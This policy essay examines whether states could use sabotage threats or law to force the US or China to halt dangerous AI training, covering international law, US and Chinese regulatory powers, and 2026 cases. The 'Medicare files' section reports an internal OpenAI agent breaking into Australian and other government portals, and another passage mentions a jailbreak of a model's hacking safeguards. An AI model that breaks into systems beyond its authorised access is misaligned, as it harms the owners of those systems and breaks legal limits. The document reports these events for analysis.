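The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen, and often cite the case of the *Caroline*, a private American steamer that supplied rebels in Canada. British forces crossed into New York in 1837 and burned the ship. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means", with no time for deliberation. A recursion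 that took months or years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, would leave time for deliberation.

The United States and some other countries claim a right to use force against an armed group abroad when the host state is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. The United States relied on this argument when it bombed Islamic State in Syria in 2014. The doctrine requires an actual or imminent armed attack, so it would not justify force against a private company for training a model, even if the company's government won't restrain it.

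There are precedents for destroying a technology before it becomes dangerous. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but few governments protested when Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to AI sabotage to change similarly, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. The muted reaction in 2007 gives some support to this view. But few governments had any interest in defending a secret Syrian reactor, whereas many have citizens and businesses that rely on American AI.

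A rival might instead call its sabotage a countermeasure, meaning a normally unlawful act intended to make another state stop breaking the law. The main difficulty is that the target state must have broken the law first. A countermeasure can't involve force, so a missile strike wouldn't qualify. The state taking it must normally ask the other to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, which rules out most covert sabotage. A brief, reversible disruption after a public warning might qualify if the company's home state had breached a duty to prevent harm. But if the data centre were in another country, the rival would also be violating that country's rights, even though it may have done nothing wrong.

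A state that pleads necessity does not have to show that the other state broke international law first. The plea can sometimes excuse breaking a rule when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". In 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered oil tanker, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil, and nobody protested. The ICJ said in 1997 that even a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. Experts disagree too much about superintelligence for a rival to show that its danger meets this test. The plea also fails if the act seriously harms another state's essential interests, which sabotaging a leading AI industry is much more likely to do than bombing a wrecked tanker.

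Deterrence creates another legal problem because it requires an open demand. A clearer threat deters better but is also easier to identify as unlawful coercion. International law prohibits states from coercing each other on matters each may decide for itself, which today include how it regulates AI research. Unexplained sabotage may be hard to classify, but a threat to disable a company's computers unless its government changes policy is plainly coercive.

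None of this will stop a government that fears for its survival. But if the sabotage is unlawful, the home state can lawfully take countermeasures, and its allies can easily justify supporting it. A rival that needs other countries' markets or goodwill would have to weigh these risks.

### Colonial Pipeline

States sometimes press another government over private conduct without attributing that conduct to the government. In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that Russia had "some responsibility to deal with this" because the criminals were in Russia.

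Biden raised the matter with President Putin at their summit in Geneva in June and listed 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that he wanted off limits. After another ransomware attack in July, he said he expected Russia to act against criminals on its soil if Washington gave it enough information to identify them.

In January 2022 Russia's security service said it had raided REvil, another ransomware group, at Washington's request. An American official said that one of the people arrested was responsible for the Colonial attack. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the cooperation collapsed.

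So one state can blame another for what private actors do without showing that it is legally responsible, and pressure based on that blame can get at least a brief result. But Washington was asking Moscow to arrest criminals who mattered little to the Russian economy. A government would give up much more by stopping a leading AI company. The pipeline had also already shut, so nobody had to argue about whether the danger was real.

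### The Medicare files

Australia responded differently to OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI had asked an internal AI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, early on 19 June, Australian time. It wrote a small test file to the server and, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), retrieved public and non-public files. The Australian government said it had no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information.

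OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address for tips from the public. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare's systems first saw the message the next day. News of the breach took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, complained directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In New York on 24 September, he said he had expressed "extreme concern" and called both the delay and the manner of the notification unacceptable (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He announced a taskforce and said the government would seek advice on whether to refer the matter to the police. According to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), the inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal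 charges.

OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, where he apologised, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI hadn't reported it.

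Australian ministers directed their complaints and questions at the company, and press accounts of their response describe no protest to the US government. Australia may have raised the breach with Washington privately, as allies often do. Publicly, it joined more than 20 other countries in backing a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway for control of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026).

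Blaming the US government would have been difficult in any case, because nothing suggests that it directed the agent or knew about the breach, and the agent had finished before even OpenAI noticed. OpenAI's agents had also got into American government sites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026). Albanese said it was up to OpenAI to explain why the breaches had happened.

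Australia could also deal with OpenAI directly, because it is a known company with executives and business interests in Australia, whereas DarkSide was an anonymous gang. The breach did little damage, and Australia is an American ally that wants investment from AI companies. China would be less inclined to accept an apology and has far less leverage over OpenAI, which doesn't offer its services there. The Medicare case shows that a government can blame a foreign AI company without publicly blaming the company's home state, but it is weak evidence of how a rival would respond to a project it saw as a threat to its survival.

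### Blame and pretext

A rival could cite many reasons to hold Washington responsible for American AI companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Congress set aside $39 billion in 2022 to subsidise chip factories. The government has also restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since that year, although it has changed the rules several times. An executive order of January 2025 made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". At the UN in September 2026, President Trump attacked calls to slow AI down, FBC News reported.

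None of this amounts to control in the ICJ's sense, and the contracts are tiny compared with the companies' own spending. But Chinese strategists don't have to apply a court's test. They would see a government that denies their country the best chips, says it wants dominance and refuses to slow its own companies down. The export controls are probably the most persuasive evidence, because they are government policy aimed at China.

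The danger is also much the same whoever owns the model. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a country's allies would be gravely concerned if it began a recursion, because they too would suffer from a loss of control. If the company keeps control of the AI, its government could buy the resulting technology or try to seize it. A rival planning for the worst would therefore care little about who owns the company. After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush said the United States would make no distinction between the terrorists and those who harboured them. A frightened government could likewise make no distinction between a dangerous AI project and the state that shelters it.

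However, many countries would suspect that a rival's justification for an attack was a pretext. Wildeford and Delaney point out that people see AI training as a normal, legitimate activity and missile strikes on data centres as "beyond the pale". A rival that attacked a commercial project would also damage its own companies' competitors. Iran's changing explanations for its strikes on Amazon show how easily an attacker can find a reason after choosing a target. Governments also have good reason to doubt secret evidence of a hidden danger, because the United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq with weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

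Suspicion that a rival's safety concerns were a pretext would weaken deterrence as well as the rival's reputation. If Washington thought Beijing was using safety as an excuse to hold back American industry, it would expect further demands after any concession, so it would have less reason to restrain its companies.

A rival could make its blame more believable by objecting only to a recursion and by holding its own companies to the same limit. It could also give the home government evidence before acting, as Biden offered to do with Moscow. But the best evidence would probably come from spying on the company, and once Washington had seen it, the company could work out how the information had leaked and close the gap. The rival would then be less able to tell whether the project had stopped.

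## Whether the United States could restrain its AI companies

On 12 June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic a letter, and within hours the company withdrew its two most capable models worldwide. A rival could reasonably conclude that Washington can restrain an AI company when it wants to, though the letter stopped people from using models that were already finished. A rival threatening sabotage would want Washington to stop a company from building the next one.

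To restrain its AI companies credibly, the United States needs the legal power to stop the work, knowledge of what the companies are doing, the political will to act, and a way to show its rival that the work has stopped. It has some of each, though less than the June episode suggests.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, was available to far fewer customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department's letter barred foreign nationals from both models wherever they lived, including Anthropic employees. The company couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

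The government ordered a suspension only for foreigners, and Anthropic complied by shutting off access worldwide. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order, and it describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

Someone had found a way around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping hackers, and the two sides disagreed about whether this justified the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had exposed only a few minor weaknesses, which other public models could also find.

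On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. In return Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

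The government could move this fast partly because one department acted alone. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that such letters, unlike licence applications, don't need sign-off from other departments, S&P Global (2026) reported.

The order affected Anthropic's research much less than its sales. It locked foreign employees out of both models for two weeks, which may have slowed some work, but it didn't forbid American staff to use the models or to train new ones. An intelligence recursion would happen inside the company and wouldn't require customers, at least until the company ran out of money. Turning customers away could even free chips for research.

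### What the law allows

No federal statute lets an official stop a company from training a model on the grounds that the model would be too dangerous. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a 2024 memorandum by Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that a thorough oversight regime would almost certainly need new legislation. Until Congress passes it, a president would have to adapt powers that were granted for other purposes. The speeds in the table are rough estimates, except the one for export controls.

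| Power | What it clearly allows | Could it stop a training run inside the country? | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: information | Making companies report on their work | No | Weeks |
| Defense Production Act: priority | Putting government orders first | Only by filling the chips with other work | Days |
| Defense Production Act: allocation | Directing materials, services and facilities | Perhaps, but almost untested | Days |
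| Export controls | Keeping controlled technology from foreigners | No, but they could remove foreign researchers | Hours |
| Emergency economic powers | Blocking dealings in which foreigners have an interest | Doubtful | Days |
| Procurement | Refusing to buy | No | Months |
| Trade regulation and state laws | Investigations, reports and fines | Only if a court agrees to an injunction | Weeks to months |

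The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, comes closest to giving the president power to stop a training run. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the act's powers differ greatly in strength. President Biden used it to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests, under an order that President Trump later rescinded. Presidents routinely use it to put defence orders ahead of a supplier's other business. The broadest provisions let a president force a company to accept a contract, or allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks the national defence requires.

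None of these powers lets the government forbid training, but a determined government might get the same effect. It could place enough priority orders for computing to fill a data centre, leaving no chips for the company's own project. It would have to pay for the computing and explain to a judge what it was for. It could instead allocate the chips to other users, although presidents have barely used that power since the Korean War.

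A court might soon block either one. Rozenshtein expects the government's case to weaken the further it goes beyond priority access to an existing product. Under the major questions doctrine, judges doubt that Congress meant to grant vast powers in vague language, and the Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. A company that received such an order would probably comply under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order. Courts can sometimes grant these within days, so a training run that the government stopped might restart the following week.

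The penalties are also modest. Wilfully defying an order under the act's priority and allocation powers carries a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, whereas wilfully breaching export controls can bring 20 years. A company with billions in revenue would ignore the fine, but its executives would take the prospect of prison seriously. When Rozenshtein wrote, Congress had extended the act only through September 2026, so any later order would require another extension.

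Export controls act faster, but the June order went beyond the Commerce Department's earlier interpretation of them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had told industry in three advisory opinions that remote use of cloud software isn't an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests the House thought the department lacked that power.

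Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also argues, by analogy with ordinary software, that the chance of someone copying a model by questioning it at length is a weak reason to call every conversation an export. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States cover source code (the instructions a programmer writes) but exempt object code (the version a computer runs), even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later.

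The government would have a stronger legal case if it applied export controls to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit for export law. Foreign researchers would then need a licence to handle them, even inside the United States, and a project could suddenly lose much of its staff. Americans could continue the work, but more slowly. The closer a company came to a recursion, the less this loss would slow it, because its AI would be doing most of the research.

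A president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers emergencies that come largely from abroad. A Chinese threat to sabotage American data centres would easily qualify. But Congress designed the act for cutting off foreigners, and the president would be using it against the threatened American company. Foreign shareholders might bring the company within the act, which covers property in which foreigners have an interest. Even for the Fable order, Harvard Law Review's essay considers the act a weaker basis than export controls, partly because it exempts "informational materials". The Supreme Court struck down tariffs imposed under the same act, so judges would closely scrutinize another ambitious use of it.

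### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government can put pressure on a company as a customer, without forbidding it anything. Anthropic's Pentagon contract ruled out using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and on 24 February he threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if Anthropic didn't agree by that Friday. Anthropic refused. Lawfare reported that the administration apparently dropped the threat and instead labelled the company a supply chain risk, with a six-month transition.

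Anthropic challenged the label in two courts under different statutes, and the courts ruled opposite ways. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company under a law that defines a supply chain risk narrowly, as an adversary that may sabotage government systems. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a law that covers "any person" who could disrupt the technology, according to *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) in the conservative outlet PJ Media.

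The court's majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the case depended on the company's actions rather than its motives. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in defence work. The ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

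The Pentagon was trying to loosen Anthropic's restrictions, the opposite of what a rival state would ask for. It also had little leverage, because the contract was worth at most about 0.6 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and losing it did not stop the company from training models.

A ban on supplying Anthropic would be far more serious, because several of its computing suppliers also sell to the Pentagon. If those suppliers had to choose between the two customers, Anthropic could lose the chips it trains on. The appeals court didn't approve anything so broad, but it deferred to the Pentagon's fears, which should encourage a government that wanted to try such a ban.

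The dispute also shows that a company may defy a threat but obey an order. In February, Anthropic held out when the government threatened to use a power against it. In June, it complied within hours with an order it thought was wrong. A rival state that wants American AI companies restrained should therefore care more about which orders American officials are willing to issue than about what they threaten.

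### Trade regulators and the states

On 30 September a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The commission can demand documents and ask a court to stop unfair or deceptive practices. These powers are suited to acting against a company that has misled its customers or let its AI agents break into other firms' computers, but poorly suited to restraining a training run that hasn't yet harmed anyone.

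State laws mostly require disclosure. Since January 2026, California, where most of the companies are based, has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has also passed a law. Fines of this size wouldn't deter a company that expected to win a race for superintelligence.

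A state could try to go further by asking a court for an injunction or refusing permits for a data centre. But if it did so because of a foreign threat, the company could argue that the state was conducting foreign policy. In 2000, the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business in Burma, because it interfered with sanctions that Congress had left to the president. A president who dislikes a state's AI law generally can't override it by executive order, as the Institute for Law & AI notes. States could therefore complicate a federal policy of restraint, but they couldn't replace it with their own.

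### What Washington knows

A government can't stop a project it doesn't know about, and companies volunteer most of what the US government learns about frontier AI. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it. Participation isn't entirely voluntary, though. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part.

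Yet the scheme covers releases, and a company could run a recursion for months on models it never intended to sell. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assesses frontier models independently, according to Kessler. But Amazon, an investor in and supplier to Anthropic, reportedly raised the concern that led to the Fable order. Kessler declined to confirm that and said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation.

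California's law comes closer to addressing the problem because it requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. The state government might therefore receive an early warning of a recursion before the federal government does.

American intelligence agencies can't fill gaps in the government's knowledge by spying, because they generally need legal process to read an American company's internal messages. Chinese spies have no such constraint. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about how easily spies could read these messages, Beijing might learn of a dangerous project in San Francisco before the White House did. Beijing could then threaten sabotage over a project that American officials didn't know about.

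Of the four conditions, knowledge would be the easiest to improve. If the Defense Production Act is in force, a president could bring back Biden's reporting requirements and extend them to AI used in research without a new statute. Congressional committees can also issue subpoenas. Democrats won both chambers in November's midterm elections, and according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the new majorities will probably investigate the technology companies' dealings over the past two years. Those investigations may focus more on favours than on recursive self-improvement, but they could produce useful documents.

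### Whether Washington wants to

The Trump administration has repeatedly said it doesn't want to slow AI down. In late September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A few days later, on 29 September, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so in the two-threshold model the expected penalty for breaking it is zero, except for embarrassment.

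On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", which is close to the opposite of what a rival would want to hear from a government it hoped would restrain its AI companies. The force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. It will also review how companies report breaches and recommend improvements under "existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Because its charter stays within existing authorities, the force is unlikely to produce a power to forbid dangerous training.

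The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the founding memorandum has the task force concentrate on criminals and foreign states that misuse American AI, and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". So the newest federal bodies exist mainly to protect the industry's lead.

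The new Congress may be more willing to restrain the companies, but it would struggle to do so if Trump objected. Early counts gave the Democrats at least 54 seats in the Senate and 252 in the House, according to Novak, in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. Even if they won every race then undecided, they would have 56 and 277. Overriding a veto takes 67 and 290 when everyone votes, so a law that Trump vetoed would need at least 11 Republican votes in the Senate and 13 in the House.

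Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* observes that this administration restrained an AI company in June, ten days after launching a voluntary scheme that suggested it would not. Officials who dislike regulation may still act when they think a particular product is dangerous, especially if they're already fighting with the company that makes it. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. But the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, and a rival state would want every leading company to stop.

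Restraining all of them would do far more damage. It would put the data-centre boom at risk, and the armed forces want the models. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that even the Fable suspension hurt the people defending computer networks, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick end to the dispute because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole industry. That ban covered only two models from one company. Halting every frontier project for a year would risk a stock market crash and push some researchers abroad.

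Companies also lobby against restraint. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. But Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours regulation. Although it objected to the June order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair process set out in law. Some chief executives might be relieved if a president ordered a general slowdown, provided that their competitors had to slow down too.

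### Acting under threat

Delaney expects Washington to take charge of AI policy once China begins to attack, and history offers some support. After Pearl Harbor, the federal government ended civilian car production in about two months. In October 1942 it ordered most gold mines to close, to free miners and machinery for more useful metals. The owners sued for compensation, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled against them. American law has therefore allowed the government to shut down a lawful industry in an emergency without compensating its owners.

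The comparison is imperfect, because those shutdowns helped the United States fight its enemies. Car makers switched to making tanks and aircraft and earned good money from them. Much of the public would see stopping a training run at China's demand as helping the enemy, and the company would get nothing in return. In 1942 Congress had also declared war and passed sweeping emergency laws.

A president who acts without Congress has weaker legal authority. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks. Eight weeks would be long enough to defuse a short crisis, but not to satisfy a rival that wanted a recursion stopped permanently.

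Whether Washington would restrain its AI companies would depend heavily on how serious the threat looked. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Americans might take a new one for a bluff. He also thinks Washington would yield more readily if Beijing agreed to limit its own AI, because the two governments could then present the result as a bargain. Until attacks had done visible damage, though, American officials would be weighing a hypothetical war against certain stock market losses.

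### The price of giving in

Yielding to a foreign threat would also hurt the president politically. His opponents would accuse him of letting Beijing decide what American companies may build, even if they agreed with the policy. If humiliation adds 40 to the state's cost of restraint in the two-threshold example, its threshold rises from 0.325 to 0.425, and a 0.4 chance of sabotage is no longer enough to make it restrain its companies. A public threat could therefore be less effective than a private one, even if both are equally believable.

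The president could hide the reason for a slowdown. Delaney suggests that Washington might attribute it to its own safety worries. There is a precedent for concealing a concession. In October 1962, President Kennedy privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey while the Soviet Union publicly withdrew its own from Cuba, and the American side of the deal stayed secret for years.

Kennedy was moving his own government's missiles, though, and nobody could sue him over it. A company ordered to abandon a project worth billions would ask a court to make the government explain why. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question from the census because it found the official explanation contrived. Judges defer more to presidents on national security, but an invented safety rationale would still be a risky defence, particularly if the company could show that its project met the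 government's own standards. The administration would then have to admit in court that it had acted because of the threat, or lose the case.

American officials would find it much easier to defend stopping a full-speed recursion on safety grounds if safety were their real reason. If they had already said that such a recursion was too dangerous for anyone to attempt, they could stop one without appearing to obey Beijing. At present they say that the danger is in coming second, so a later retreat would look like surrender.

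### Convincing the rival

If the United States did restrain its companies, it would still have to show China that the restraint was real. The Fable suspension was unusually easy to check because anyone could try to use the model and fail. Outsiders can't check a halted training run that way. Letters like the one Anthropic received are confidential, and that one became public only because Bloomberg obtained it. If the government had secretly ordered a company to stop a recursion, China might have seen only that the data centre was still busy.

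Washington could visibly restrain its AI companies by switching off whole data centres, but that would also stop the ordinary business that pays for them. Stopping only the dangerous research would cost far less, but a rival would have almost no way to confirm it from abroad. The outside auditors in the White House accord work for American companies, and Beijing has no reason to trust their reports even if it could read them.

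Restraint also has to last. Lutnick ended the Fable controls with a single letter. Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules, and in May 2025 his administration rescinded a rule that would have controlled the export of model weights. A Chinese official who accepted an executive order as proof of restraint would be relying on the current president not to change his mind and on the winner of the 2028 election to keep the order in place. A statute would reassure him more, because a later president couldn't revoke it alone and the public fight needed to pass it would be evidence that the United States was serious. But passing a statute would take months or years, and a rival that believed a recursion had already begun might not wait.

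## Whether China could restrain its AI companies

A threat to Beijing could stop DeepSeek or Alibaba if Chinese companies do what Beijing wants, as outsiders often assume. China would then be the strong host state that triadic coercion needs. In 2026 Beijing made AI companies withdraw products, give up a foreign owner and wait months for chips, but it isn't publicly known to have ordered a company to stop training a model.

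### What Beijing can do to a company

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer most chatbots to the public. The rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore run an intelligence recursion inside its own data centre without registering anything.

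On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on some measure, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). In the meantime they must register such exports, and an account linked to the state broadcaster announced six days after the proposal that DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Both requirements apply only to exports, so neither would restrain a company that keeps a dangerous model in China.

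Planned rules might go further. In early November, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said China intends to build safety measures into AI development (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). According to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a planned law would also cover data, computing power and algorithms, but it has no timetable. Such a law could give Beijing clearer power over training than any American statute gives Washington.

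Beijing also has people inside the companies. The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any enterprise with at least three full party members. In 2021 a state-backed fund took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of its three board seats. Party members and state-appointed directors can tell officials about a project and carry instructions back. But a company's party secretary is often one of its executives, whose career depends on the company's success. The ByteDance subsidiary runs news and video apps, so the state's director may know little about AI research.

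Officials can also restrict the travel of key staff. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. This protects Chinese know-how but doesn't stop researchers from training models in China.

Many local governments subsidise computing for smaller AI companies and could withdraw the subsidy. Alibaba and the other large companies have their own data centres, so Beijing would have to order the centres closed or cut off their electricity. It would probably be willing to do so in an emergency. In July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, wrecking a large industry within months, which no American president could do by decree.

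### Products, a deal and chips

China's internet regulator issued rules on human-like AI services in April 2026 to stop users, especially children, from becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots. ByteDance's Doubao, which has more than 300 million monthly users, withdrew its custom personas on 15 July, the day the rules took effect. Alibaba's Qwen had begun removing its own on 10 July, and Tencent's Yuanbao had done so in June, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*.

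Three of China's largest technology companies met a deadline or beat it, but they gave up only a feature. The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* notes that ByteDance sent its users to a separate companion app. One provision does restrict training, by forbidding companies to use sensitive conversations for it. Regulators will find that provision much harder to enforce, because checking the training data takes access to the company's files, whereas anyone can open Doubao and see that the personas are gone.

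Manus is an AI agent that writes research reports and does similar office work. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022. After an American venture-capital firm invested in 2025, the company closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore without asking for approval, according to Reuters' *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Meta bought the company that December. China's commerce ministry opened an investigation in January. In March, regulators summoned the two founders to Beijing, and later barred them from leaving the country.

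On 27 April the NDRC prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) calls this probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under security rules that date from 2021. A person briefed on the decision told the *Financial Times* that a finished deal is hard to undo and that the order was mostly a warning (The Decoder, *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*). Yet *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reported that Meta had cut its operational and data ties with Manus by June. On 11 August Manus said it was becoming independent again.

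Beijing's order showed impressive reach, since the buyer, Meta, was American and Manus was in Singapore. It surely helped that the founders were in China and that Meta earned a lot from Chinese advertisers. But Beijing had failed to stop Manus from leaving China in the first place, and the order concerned who owned the company, which has continued to develop its agent.

Chips are more central to a frontier project. In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, but Beijing held up the imports. MPost's *China Clears Major Tech Firms To Buy Over 400K Nvidia H200 Chips* (2026) reported in January that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million and that Beijing had approved 400,000. As of May, none had shipped. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Beijing was protecting its own chip industry, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including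 ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*.

In July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200 chips if they explained how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Moon's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had received 10,000 each by August. Those 20,000 chips are about 1 percent of the reported orders.

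A government that can block 99 percent of the chips its companies want to import can slow them down. It also learns something about their plans when they have to justify each purchase. But Beijing slowed the whole industry to help domestic chipmakers, and the chips already in Chinese data centres kept running. It also loosened its restrictions slightly once the shortage began to hurt. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) quotes analysts who thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck".

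The companies' response to the October export proposal comes closest to restraint for safety. The ministries want to ban exports of AI that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson report that within weeks, while the rule was still a draft, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with weaker hacking abilities. The companies might have done some of this without the proposal. Z.ai reviewed its GLM-5.3 model for security before releasing it in August, two months before the proposal, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has said that such models will soon be able to do real harm. A company can also weaken the version it publishes and keep the stronger one for itself.

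### Where control runs out

Several Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI. The internet regulator focuses on content and users, the commerce ministry on technology leaving the country, and the planning agency on investment and growth. In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes Chinese technology regulation as volatile, with agencies doing little until the top leadership signals concern and then overreacting. If AI follows this pattern, a foreign threat might produce no response for months and then a shutdown far broader than the rival state asked for.

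Local officials may not carry out central orders, especially when local companies bring in jobs and taxes. The best precedent is Bitcoin mining, which also relies on buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity. Beijing began a crackdown on mining in May 2021. Cambridge University estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from more than two-fifths that spring to zero in July, but was back above a fifth by September, apparently because miners were operating in secret. An outsider who checked in July would have thought the ban had worked. A frontier AI training run would be harder to hide, because it needs far more computers working together.

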